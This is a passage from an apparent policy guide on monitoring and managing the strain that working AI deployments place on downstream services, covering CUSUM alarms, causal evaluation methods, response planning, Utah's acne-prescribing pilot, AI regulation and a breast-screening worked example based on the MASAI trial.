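Suppose the council reads all ten of its indicators once a month, which makes 120 readings a year. If nothing has changed and the readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 4.55% of them will lie more than two standard deviations from the average, and 0.27% more than three. Alarms set at two standard deviations would therefore give about 5.5 false alarms a year (120 × 0.0455), and alarms set at three would give about one every three years.

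With alarms set at two standard deviations, at least one of ten independent indicators would give a false alarm in 37% of months, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Some of the council's indicators aren't independent, because the panel's headroom is its hours minus its load. This doesn't change the average number of false alarms per year, but related indicators tend to give false alarms together, and the council might mistake the second for confirmation of the first.

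Successive readings should also be independent. Queue length doesn't suit a simple control chart, because most people waiting this week will still be waiting next week. The number of new appeals is a better measure to chart.

Wide limits reduce false alarms but delay real ones. Suppose a lasting change raises an indicator's average by one standard deviation. An upper limit set three standard deviations above the old average is only two above the new one, so each reading has a 2.275% chance of crossing it. The first alarm then takes about 44 readings on average (1/0.02275), or three years and eight months if readings are monthly.

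A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart is much faster because it adds up small excesses that a control chart treats separately. With the usual settings (k = 0.5 and h = 5), it detects the same rise after about 10 readings. NIST and the textbook chapter both give both figures.

| Alarm rule | Readings between false alarms | False alarms a year from ten monthly indicators | Readings to detect a rise of one standard deviation | Readings to detect a rise of three |
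|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond two standard deviations | 22 | 5.5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Beyond three standard deviations | 370 | 0.3 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | 465 | 0.3 | 10 | 2.6 |

The control chart is slightly faster for large changes, so the textbook chapter notes that people often use both.

Another option is to add rules to the control chart, such as an alarm after eight readings in a row on one side of the average. One popular set, the Western Electric rules, produces a false alarm about every 92 readings, or 1.3 a year for the council. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen advise choosing the rules before collecting data. Otherwise managers can pick rules that confirm what they already believe.

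### How to calculate a CUSUM

The charities' general advice service shows how a CUSUM works. Refused claimants used to ask for an average of 20 hours of advice a week, with a standard deviation of 5 hours. The charities can spare only 5 more hours a week, so a lasting rise of one standard deviation would use up all of that time.

1. Choose the smallest lasting rise worth detecting, which here is 5 hours.
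2. Set k to half of that rise, or 2.5 hours, and h to five standard deviations, or 25 hours.
3. Each week, subtract the baseline average and k from the new reading, and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total exceeds h.

Written as a formula, where x is the new reading and m is the baseline average, the calculation is

new total = max(0, old total + x − m − k)

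| Week | Hours requested | Hours minus 22.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 21 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 6 | 23 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 28 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 8 | 25 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| 9 | 29 | 6.5 | 27 (alarm) |

No week reached the control chart's limit of 35 hours, so a manager who looked at each week separately would have seen nothing unusual. The total was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the rise began around week 4. The average since then is 27 hours, 2 more than the charities can provide.

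Subtracting k keeps ordinary variation from adding up to an alarm. An average week takes 2.5 hours off the total, so the total keeps returning to zero unless demand has grown. By NIST's figures, lowering h from five standard deviations to four brings a true alarm about two readings sooner but makes false alarms nearly three times as frequent.

A change is most likely just after launch, so the council could start the total at half of h instead of zero. According to the textbook chapter, this *head start* cuts the average time to detect a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while shortening the average gap between false alarms only slightly, from 465 readings to 430. The council should also ask the charities to count every week during the first few months, because ten readings would take 40 weeks if they counted only one week in four.

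### Alarm levels based on capacity or harm

Past variation shows whether something has changed, but not whether the change matters. A charity's chart can be stable even if the charity has turned away ten people a week for years. NIST distinguishes *control limits*, which show whether a process is behaving consistently, from *specification limits*, which show whether its product will work as intended.

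The panel's control chart gives an alarm at 12 appeals in a week, which take 72 hours of work, but the panel has only 50 hours a week. If appeals rise to 9 a week, the backlog grows by 4 hours a week, yet each week has only about a 20% chance of setting off the alarm. In the radiotherapy study, by contrast, the control limits were usually narrower than the limits for safe clinical use, so a reading could be outside the control limits and still be safe.

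Where the council knows a stage's capacity, it should base the alarm level on that. For the panel, it could set the alarm at an average load of 42 hours a week over eight weeks, which is 84% of capacity, because long waits develop before a stage is full. With the old average of 5 appeals a week, ordinary variation would push an eight-week average above this level less than 1% of the time.

The alarm level must also leave time to respond. Suppose the load is growing by half an hour a week and new panel members take 26 weeks to recruit. The load will grow by 13 hours before they arrive, so the alarm has to come at 50 − 13 = 37 hours. Ordinary variation alone would push the load above that level about 7% of the time. Some extra false alarms are probably worth accepting, because a higher alarm level would leave too little time to prevent a backlog.

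The alarm level for a rare, severe harm should be based on how serious the harm is. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the example of a hospital with seven patients, each with a 1.25% risk of a certain failure. The chance that none of them will suffer it is 92%, and it is still 84% if the odds of failure double, so a chart would usually show no failures in either case. The eviction adviser sees only about four people a week, so the council should set the alarm level at one and investigate whenever a tenant loses a home after failing to get an appointment.

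Limits based on past variation are still useful for indicators with no obvious danger point, such as the number of people who open the online appeal form and never send it.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

Suppose the panel's alarm goes off six months after launch. Appeals have averaged 9 a week since launch, up from 5 in the six months before. Over the same year, rents rose and the government changed its rules on evidence. The panel needs help whatever the cause, but the council has to know whether the AI system caused the increase before changing the system or extending it to other benefits.

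The council should first check whether refusals have risen or a larger share of refused claimants are appealing, since the number of appeals is the number of refusals multiplied by the share who appeal. Previously, 25% of 20 refused claimants appealed, which made 5 appeals. Now there are 9. If there are now 36 refusals and a quarter of those claimants still appeal, the extra appeals come from extra refusals, and the AI system may have brought in more people who don't qualify. If there are still 20 refusals but 45% of the claimants appeal, the cause is more likely to be a confusing letter or a charity's campaign. The council finds 36 refusals, which fits the first explanation.

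To find out what caused the refusals, the council needs to estimate how many appeals it would have received without the AI system, and some methods are much more reliable than others.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What could still explain the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after launch | Ordinary variation | Anything else that changed, including an earlier trend |
| Interrupted time series | A steady trend that began before launch | Another event at about the same time |
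| Unaffected sites | National changes and shared seasons | A local event, or sites that were already diverging |
| Staggered rollout | A single local event | The reasons for choosing some districts first |
| Randomised rollout | Systematic differences between districts | Chance, and effects that spread between districts |

**A before-and-after comparison** shows that appeals rose from 130 in six months to 234, an increase of 4 a week. The rise is far too large to be chance, but this comparison can't separate the AI system's effect from that of changes in rents, rules or anything else.

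**Interrupted time series.** The council plots its weekly figures and finds that appeals were already growing before launch, from about 4 a week to 6. If that trend had continued, they would have averaged 7 a week after launch, so only 2 of the extra 4 need another explanation. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020), in *Corrigendum to*, their earlier tutorial on the method, give the equation as

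Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Y is the number of appeals in week T, and T₀ is the week of the launch. X is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the launch, β₂ is the jump at launch, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Here β₁ is about 0.08 appeals a week. If the extra appeals came all at once, β₂ is 2 and β₃ is zero.

According to the original tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016), the method suits changes with a clear start date, and researchers should state in advance what kind of effect they expect, which they often fail to do. For the council, a gradual rise is more plausible than a jump, because people take time to hear about the system.

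A forecast based on six months of such small numbers is also imprecise. The predicted average is 7, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 10, which includes the 9 appeals that the panel received. Two years of earlier records would narrow a forecast like this to about one appeal either way, which is another reason to use a long baseline.

**Unaffected sites.** Two neighbouring councils of similar size don't use the AI system, and their appeals rose by an average of 2.5 a week over the same period. Rents and the new rules affected them too, so the best estimate of the system's effect is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 appeals a week. With numbers this small, anything from roughly zero to three is plausible. The estimate also depends on the neighbours being unaffected by the system. If their residents use the same charities, and the charities now turn some of them away, fewer will appeal and the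 system's effect will look larger than it is.

**Staggered rollout.** The council could have launched in four districts, three months apart. If appeals rose in each district soon after its own start, a single event, such as a new charity opening in March, couldn't explain all four rises. The study of the software company similarly compared developers who started using AI in different months. The method can mislead if the council starts with the districts where claims are already growing fastest. After the last district starts, no district without the system remains for comparison.

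**Randomised rollout.** Choosing at random which neighbourhoods get the system first removes that problem, but it doesn't make small numbers more informative. If a full launch would add 1.5 appeals a week across the city, and a random half of the neighbourhoods get the system for six months, that half would produce about 117 appeals and the other half about 98. A gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five even if the system had no effect.

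Comparing claims would be more informative because there are far more of them, and it makes sense to test for a cause at the point in the chain where the numbers are largest. If the system raises claims by 30%, one half of the city would send about 1,690 in six months and the other 1,300, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The council could then calculate how many refusals and appeals the extra claims produce.

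The council has to decide on a staggered or randomised rollout before launch. If everyone gets a system at once, as happened when chatbots reached people who file court cases, the council can use only the weaker methods to find the cause of a change.

### Effects that appear only at scale

Even a randomised trial can give the wrong answer when the people in it compete for something limited, such as jobs. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied a French programme that paid private agencies to help unemployed young graduates find work. They tested whether the graduates it helped were simply taking jobs from others.

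They first randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then chose at random which people in each area would get the offer. This produced three groups: people who were offered help, people in the same areas who were not, and people in areas where nobody was. Nearly 30,000 job seekers took part.

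J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* reports that, after eight months, job seekers offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in the same areas who weren't offered it. If the trial had compared only these two groups, the programme would have looked like a success. But those who weren't offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than job seekers in areas without the programme. Compared with those areas, the people offered help had therefore gained only about 0.4 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the most competitive job markets, those who weren't offered help were 7.7 points behind job seekers in areas without the programme. After twelve months, even the advantage over people in the same area had disappeared.

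Only 35% of those offered help took it up, so the net gain is small partly because it is averaged over many people who never saw a counsellor. Jobs are also an unusually clear case of rivalry, and many AI deployments will displace nobody. But the same problem arises whenever people compete for a place in a queue, a share of a budget or an employer's attention, as job applicants with AI-written letters do.

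The design would also work for queues. Suppose the council has several districts, each with its own charity that can see 25 people a week. A charity gets 20 people a week if no claimants have the AI system, 22 if half do and 24 if all do. By the simple queueing formula (one divided by the headroom), the mean time from request to completed appointment is 1.4, 2.3 and 7 days respectively. Comparing districts shows this effect, which a comparison of claimants within one district would miss. The comparison between districts also shows that the second half of the rollout adds about five times as much waiting as the first.

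Even a council with too few districts for this design can make its pilot more informative at no extra cost. It can give the system to every claimant in one district that has its own charity, instead of to 5% of claimants across the city. The charity would then face close to the full load, and the council would learn about the queue while it affects only one district.

### Slow outcomes and unfinished cases

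The council's homelessness figures arrive seven months late. If a lasting rise of one standard deviation takes ten monthly readings to detect, the alarm comes about 17 months after the rise begins. A staggered rollout that finishes within nine months would leave hardly any time to compare districts on this outcome, so the council may need to keep one district without the system for longer.

Meanwhile, the council needs an earlier indicator, such as the share of refused claimants who get an appointment before their deadline, and it can use old records to check whether this predicts homelessness. If 2% of those who got an appointment last year later lost their homes, compared with 6% of those who didn't, the indicator is probably worth watching. But the people who missed out may have had more problems to begin with, so the council shouldn't assume that every 100 extra appointments would keep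 four people in their homes.

Early figures for waiting times can be too low, because the cases that finish first are usually the quick ones. Suppose half of all appeals take 4 weeks and the other half take 20, so the true average is 12. Ten weeks after launch, a manager calculates the average wait for finished appeals that were filed after launch. Only quick ones have finished, so the average is 4 weeks, and the manager reports that waits have fallen by two-thirds even though they haven't changed.

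Averages by closing date can also mislead in the other direction. If the panel spends a month clearing its oldest appeals, the average wait among cases closed that month will rise, even though the panel is doing what it should.

The simplest remedy is to group appeals by filing month and report the share finished within a fixed time, such as eight weeks. The council must wait until every appeal in a group is at least eight weeks old before reporting that share, and must compare it with the eight-week shares of earlier groups.

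The *Kaplan–Meier method* also uses newer cases. Suppose people filed 60 appeals at least eight weeks ago and another 40 exactly four weeks ago. Within four weeks of filing, 30 of the 100 had finished, so 70% were still open. Only the older appeals have been open long enough to measure the next four weeks. Of the 42 still open at four weeks, 21 finished in the following four, so half remained. The estimated share still open after eight weeks is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The method assumes that the newer appeals will go on to finish at the same rate as the older ones. If the queue is growing, they will take longer, so the council should treat 35% as a low estimate.

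## Acting on a warning and deciding who is responsible

An alarm is useful only if somebody responds to it. Suppose the council's appeals panel is falling behind by 10 hours a week, as forecast, and after the alarm goes off managers spend 12 weeks arguing about whether the panel, the benefits department or the AI supplier should act. The backlog grows by another 120 hours. If the council then adds 20 hours to the panel's weekly capacity, the backlog shrinks by 10 hours a week. Clearing those 120 hours takes 12 more weeks, so each week of argument adds a week to the recovery.

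The council can avoid most of this by deciding before launch who will respond to each alarm, how, and by when. People can agree more easily then because nobody has a success to defend yet. After launch, the benefits manager can point to decisions made in a day, and the backlog looks like the panel's own problem.

The person who responds to a warning needs authority over the AI system or the budget. The panel clerk produces the weekly figures but can't pause the system or hire anyone, so the clerk shouldn't be responsible for acting on them.

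| Alarm | Who acts | Deadline | First action | If the strain continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel load averages 42 hours a week over eight weeks | Director of benefits | Five working days | Stop offering the system to more residents | Pay for more panel hours |
| Charities' running total of excess advice hours passes 25 | Director of benefits | Five working days | Pay for temporary advisers | Fund a permanent post |
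| A tenant loses a home after failing to get an appointment | Housing manager | Next working day | House the tenant and call everyone still waiting | Fund a second eviction adviser |
| Awards are on course to exceed the yearly budget | Finance manager | One month | Release the reserve | Ask councillors for more money |

The first action should be quick and easy to reverse, because some alarms are false. If the council pauses the rollout for two weeks by mistake, some residents wait three weeks for a decision, as they did before. Hiring panel members by mistake would be much more expensive, so the council can look for the cause first.

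It also helps to agree on what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. The council could have the rollout stop automatically unless the director gives written reasons for continuing. Otherwise, a director can let the strain continue by not replying.

Some planned responses may be illegal. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications, and they advise governments to have lawyers check each possible response in advance.

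### Comparing the possible actions

| Action | How soon it helps | Main cost to the system's owner | Who else may bear a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the rollout | Days | Later benefits | People still waiting for the system |
| Cap the volume passed on | Days | A visible queue of its own | People in that queue |
| Fund capacity in the receiving system | Months | Wages and training | Services that lose staff to it |
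| Redesign the handover | Weeks or months | Staff time and a slightly worse headline metric | People asked for more information |
| Use AI in the receiving system | Months | Purchase and testing | Staff who must check it |
| Restrict access | Days | Very little | People least able to meet the new condition |
| Withdraw the system | Days, if the old process still exists | The whole benefit | Everyone the system helped |

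Slowing the rollout works best when the team knows how much strain each new user adds. The council forecasts that each extra claim will give the panel an hour of work on average. The panel's load is 30 hours a week and the alarm level is 42, so it can take 12 of the 30 extra claims expected each week before reaching that level. The council could offer the system to about 40% of residents and wait until the panel has more members before expanding further. This assumes that later users will behave like earlier ones.

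A cap moves the queue to the system's owner. In the home-adaptation example, the city could send the therapists at most 95 approved residents a week and keep the other 35 on its own list. Those residents would wait just as long, but the city would see the queue, could put the most urgent cases first and would have to answer the complaints, which would give it a good reason to pay for more therapists.

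The most direct remedy is to pay for more capacity. To handle 60 hours of work a week at 84% of capacity, the panel needs about 71 hours, 21 more than it has. At £60 an hour, the extra hours would cost about £66,000 a year. The money should come from the AI project's budget, because otherwise the panel pays part of the project's cost and the project looks cheaper than it is. Hiring may also move the strain elsewhere, for example to the charities if their advisers leave to join the panel.

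Redesigning the handover can be cheaper. Suppose four in ten appeals happen because the claimant forgot to send a document. If the system requests the document before refusing the claim, appeals fall from ten a week to six and the panel's load falls to 36 hours. Claims with missing documents will then take longer than a day, so the headline metric gets worse. A manager whose bonus depends on that metric may resist the change, even though it is clearly a good one.

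AI might instead summarise the evidence for each appeal, reducing the panel's time per appeal from six hours to four and its load to 40 hours. The council would need to test the summaries for errors and keep checking a sample of the panel's decisions.

Withdrawing the system is often harder than it looks. The council needs staff who can still decide claims by hand, and the existing backlog remains. About ten people a week who are entitled to help would also go without it again. Withdrawal makes sense when the harm is severe and nothing else will work in time, or when the system's benefit was small.

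### How governments have responded to surges

Many services can't slow or withdraw the system that strains them, because the public is using ordinary chatbots. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 possible surges, and governments had responded explicitly to 56% of them. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and redesigned the service in 13. *Friction* means anything that makes a request harder to send, such as a fee, an in-person appointment or a limit on the number of requests.

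Most of these responses were small. The AI tools usually handled one step, such as sorting opinions in public comments or spotting fake medical certificates in Brazil. The redesigns were minor, like a South Korean service that checks whether court case numbers are real. Larger redesigns can take years and often need new laws.

Adding friction is the fastest option. Japanese authorities used IP addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Based on earlier surges, Schmitz and colleagues expect responses like these to stop most surges, but they didn't measure whether the responses worked in the cases they studied.

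### The case against friction, and for it

Suppose the council charges £40 to appeal. A claimant with savings and a 20% chance of winning £1,000 has good reason to pay. Another claimant has a 90% chance of winning the same amount but can't pay, because they have only £15 left until payday, so the fee stops the stronger case. A compulsory appointment has a similar effect, because it takes an hour for somebody with a car and flexible work but may cost a carer a day's pay.

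AI may make this unfairness worse. Friction that only requires effort, such as a long form or a puzzle to prove the user is human, will stop fewer people as AI agents improve. The friction that still works will mostly require money, identity documents or the means to travel, which poor people are more likely to lack.

Even so, friction can be the right choice in a sudden surge. Suppose a panel that can hear 50 hours of appeals a week starts getting 100, and new members take 26 weeks to recruit. By then the backlog will be 1,300 hours, or half a year's work at the old capacity. If the panel hears appeals in order, a family facing eviction will wait as long as somebody disputing £5. Long waits also do the most harm to people with no savings.

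Now suppose repeat appeals from a few dozen people take up 55 of the 100 hours. Limiting each person to one open appeal would cut the load to about 45 hours within days, and most claimants would never notice. This seems much better than a fee. The limit requires a reliable way to identify people, which is one reason Schmitz and colleagues recommend linking the most exposed services to digital identity systems. It won't help if the appeals are longer rather than more numerous, but the panel could then limit the number of pages or use a form with short answers.

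mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* makes a useful distinction between deliberate and accidental rationing. If a service can't help everyone, it should choose openly whom to help first, rather than let the difficulty of the process decide. The British Academy, for example, chooses partly at random among applications that score above a cutoff, which saves applicants and assessors the work of making ever finer distinctions.

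mySociety, a British charity that builds websites for dealing with public bodies, also suggests making one person's request useful to others. Its site WhatDoTheyKnow publishes freedom of information requests and the answers, so the next person may not need to ask. This works for questions with a common answer, but it can't replace an individual housing payment.

A council that does add friction should set an end date, exempt people on low incomes and keep a route open for people who can't use the internet. It should also compare who applied before and after the change. If appeals halve overall but fall by three-quarters in the poorest districts, the council should lift the restriction or narrow it, even if the panel's queue has gone.

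### Utah's acne pilot and what its stages would miss

An owner can plan in advance to slow a rollout by releasing the system in stages, starting with a few users and adding more only after meeting set conditions. On 5 October 2026, the US state of Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI app from the company Nolla Health prescribes creams and gels for mild or moderate acne. Bruce (2026) reports three stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews prescriptions after the app has issued them, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample.

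Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage with a separate group of 500 patients and daily reviews. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a final stage with monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions.

To move on, the app must match the physicians' judgement on prescriptions at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop" (a reason why a patient shouldn't have the drug), according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The company must also report harmful reactions within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

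An app that worked perfectly would pass these tests whatever its effect on dermatologists. Nolla hopes the app will relieve them of routine acne cases so that they can see patients at risk of skin cancer. But the company estimates, in a figure quoted in KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, that about 100,000 people in Utah have acne and only about 10% of them ever see a dermatologist. Most of the app's users may be people who would never have seen one anyway.

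Suppose 20,000 people use the app and 10% of them, or 2,000, would have seen a dermatologist without it. If the app sends 5% of its users to a dermatologist, that number falls to 1,000, but if it sends 15%, the number rises to 3,000, and they will probably be harder cases. Dermatologists get relief only if the app refers a smaller share of users than would have gone anyway. Nolla's own clinicians will see some of the difficult cases first, so the true referral rate may be low, but somebody needs to measure it.

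The early stages are too small to reveal this. Even at 15%, the first 500 patients would produce 75 referrals across the state, compared with 50 without the app. The average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days, according to Nolla, and 25 more referrals would hardly affect it.

Other people may also get more work. Pharmacists may have to answer questions that patients would have asked their doctors. If physicians check 10% of 20,000 prescriptions at five minutes each, they will need about 167 hours. Trainee dermatologists, however, may see fewer simple cases.

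The state does receive monthly reports. Zach Boyd, who runs its AI policy office, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that they include information such as the number of patients served and the outcomes observed. An earlier Utah pilot for repeat prescriptions had a wider list of measures, including patient access, workflow efficiency and cost, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*. Utah could widen the list for the acne pilot too, by adding the wait for a suspected skin cancer appointment. It could also run a full-scale pilot in one county that has dermatologists.

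Other parts of the pilot are worth copying. After Utah's medical licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it about the earlier pilot, Nolla met the board before approval, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. The agreement also has an end date. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that such agreements adjust a rule for one product for a limited, supervised period, so the pilot can continue only if the state decides to let it.

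### What laws and standards require

The main AI laws and standards deal mostly with systems that fail. Some are broad enough to cover strain caused by a system that works, but none clearly requires the system's owner to check whether the next office can cope.

| Text | Who it applies to | Force | Does it reach strain from a working system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Binding from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Hardly |
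| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Mainly public bodies and private providers of public services | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Partly, where people's rights are at risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Companies that supply high-risk AI | Binding since 2 August 2026, but with little effect yet | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that adopts it | Voluntary | Yes, in principle |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Binding on agencies | Partly |
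| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that adopts it | Voluntary | Yes, in principle |

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those that decide who gets public benefits. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must follow its instructions, have competent people oversee it and monitor how it operates. They must suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. In theory, this duty could cover a system that overwhelms an appeals panel, but that reading would be a stretch. Employers must also tell their own workers about the system before using it, but they don't have to tell a charity's advisers.

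Article 27 is more promising. It requires an assessment, before first use, of which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harm they may suffer and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, so a council in the EU could reasonably include a growing tribunal queue in its assessment, although an adviser's extra workload is much harder to include.

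The original text of Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires suppliers to collect data on how a system performs and whether it still complies with the Act. A benefits system that makes every decision correctly could meet this requirement while the appeals queue doubles.

The dates in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. It didn't change the date of Article 72, but the requirements that suppliers must monitor under that article don't apply until the later dates. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027.

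The Digital Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the Act's duties begin, until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Adding users doesn't count as a design change. A private company could therefore expand an old system from 1,000 customers to a million without triggering the new duties, even though strain on others is most likely during such growth.

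The American framework from NIST (2023) covers a wider range of harms, including damage to connected systems as well as to individuals. It also recommends that organisations collect feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the AI. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), an international standard on impact assessment, covers effects on individuals, groups and society. An organisation could easily map second-order effects as part of following either document, but neither requires it to pay for the panel's extra hours.

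The US memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. For uses with significant effects on people's rights or safety, agencies must assess the impact in advance, keep monitoring it and, where appropriate, offer a timely human review. An agency with a long appeals queue would struggle to offer timely reviews, so it has a reason to monitor the queue. The memorandum doesn't cover a private company whose product sends thousands of extra claims to the agency.

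For now, a written agreement between the system's owner and each receiving system is probably the most reliable way to make somebody responsible. It should cover the supply of data, the alarm levels, who acts and who pays. A small charity has little bargaining power once the system is running, so the council should sign before launch.

### When many owners each add a little

Suppose ten councils share one regional tribunal, which has 20 spare hours a week. Each council launches its own AI system, which adds 4 hours of appeals a week. Each divides its extra load by the tribunal's spare hours, gets 0.2 and correctly concludes that it would cause no serious strain alone. Together they add 40 hours a week, so the backlog grows by 20 hours a week.

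No single council caused the backlog in the usual sense, because it would still grow by 16 hours a week if any one of them stopped using AI. The councils would not notice the backlog in their own figures. The tribunal can see the total but may not know which councils are using AI.

Each council should therefore ask the tribunal who else is sending more work, and compare the tribunal's spare capacity with the extra work they all plan to send. English rules on environmental assessment already require something similar of developers, who must consider a large project's effects together with those of other existing or approved projects. The tribunal could help by publishing its spare capacity and keeping a list of planned launches.

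The councils then have to share the capacity or pay for more. If the tribunal keeps 8 of its 20 spare hours in reserve, each council could add 1.2 hours and offer its system to about 30% of its residents. Letting the first councils to launch use all 12 hours would be simpler but would reward rushing. Or each council could pay for the 4 hours it adds. At £60 an hour, that is £240 a week each, or £2,400 for all 40 hours. English councils can already ask housebuilders to contribute to the schools and roads that new residents will need.

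Making the owner pay can be seriously unfair. If a charity builds a free tool that helps people claim what the law already promises them, charging it for each appeal would punish it for succeeding. The tribunal was affordable partly because people didn't use their rights. That isn't the charity's fault, so the government should pay in such a case. A company that takes a share of each award and files thousands of weak appeals has much less claim to public money. The Netherlands has taken a similar view of objections to property tax valuations. According to Schmitz and colleagues, it stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain requests but left residents free to object themselves.

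General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case because there may be nobody to charge for the extra load on public services. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help dealing with government. Google can't know which of these requests will lead to an appeal at a particular tribunal, and the users are doing nothing wrong. Public services will have to monitor the load themselves, and governments will have to fund the capacity to handle it or openly decide whom to serve first.

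## A worked example of AI in a breast cancer screening programme

An invented regional programme takes mammograms (breast X-rays) of 100,000 women a year, or 2,000 a week for 50 weeks. Two radiologists read each mammogram. If they suspect cancer, they *recall* the woman for more images, an ultrasound scan and sometimes a biopsy. The programme plans to use AI to help read the mammograms, and its headline metric is cancers found per hour of radiologist time.

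The medical rates below come from published results, mainly from the Swedish MASAI trial. Every local figure is invented, including clinic and operating slots, staff numbers, working hours and time per case.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read the about 7% that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists always made the final decision.

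Most of the results in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last row, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, shows the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening.

| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) | Difference per 100,000 women |
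|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | −92,000 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 | +140 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 | +150 |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 772 | 765 | +10 |
| Consensus meetings on difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 | +110 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | −20 |

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because they show what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI led to at most 20% more of them. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI met that limit, but the trial didn't prove that it reduces interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

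These are strong results from a large randomised trial. They come from one reading centre, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, in a country that recalls few women, so another programme may get different results.

### The success assumption

The MASAI trial didn't measure reading time, but Lång, Josefsson and colleagues assume 50 readings an hour in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the trial. At that speed and at MASAI's rates, the programme's radiologists now spend 4,150 hours a year on 207,500 readings and find about 500 cancers, or 12 per 100 hours. With AI, they would spend 2,310 hours on 115,500 readings and find about 640 cancers, or 28 per 100 hours.

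The success assumption is therefore that, from the first week, AI supports every reading and the programme finds 28 cancers per 100 hours of reading.

About 140 of the 150 extra recalls a year would lead to a cancer diagnosis, so almost all the extra work for clinics and hospitals would come from correct results. This makes the programme an unusually clear case of second-order effects.

### The map and the extra load

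The team starts with the recalled women and follows them through the recall clinic, the nurses who support them, the biopsy room, the pathology laboratory and the operating theatre. It then asks who read the mammograms before the AI was introduced and who learned from that work, and adds the radiologists and their trainees to the map. Finally, it asks whether every woman with a newly found cancer benefits from the diagnosis, and adds the women whose cancer would never have harmed them.

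| Receiving system | Extra load | Headroom (invented) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall clinics | 3 women a week | 11 of 50 weekly appointments | 0.3 |
| Nurses who support recalled women | 1.5 hours a week | 5 hours | 0.3 |
| Biopsy | 3 a week | 5 a week | 0.6 |
| Pathology | 8.6 hours a week | 10 hours | 0.9 |
| Surgery | 2.8 operations a week | 2 of 18 weekly slots | 1.4 |
| Radiologists' practice | 3,680 fewer readings each a year | 3,300 above the local minimum | 1.1 |
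| Training of new readers | 92,100 fewer shared examinations a year | 85,000 more than trainees need | 1.1 |
| Treatment of harmless cancers | Unknown | None | – |

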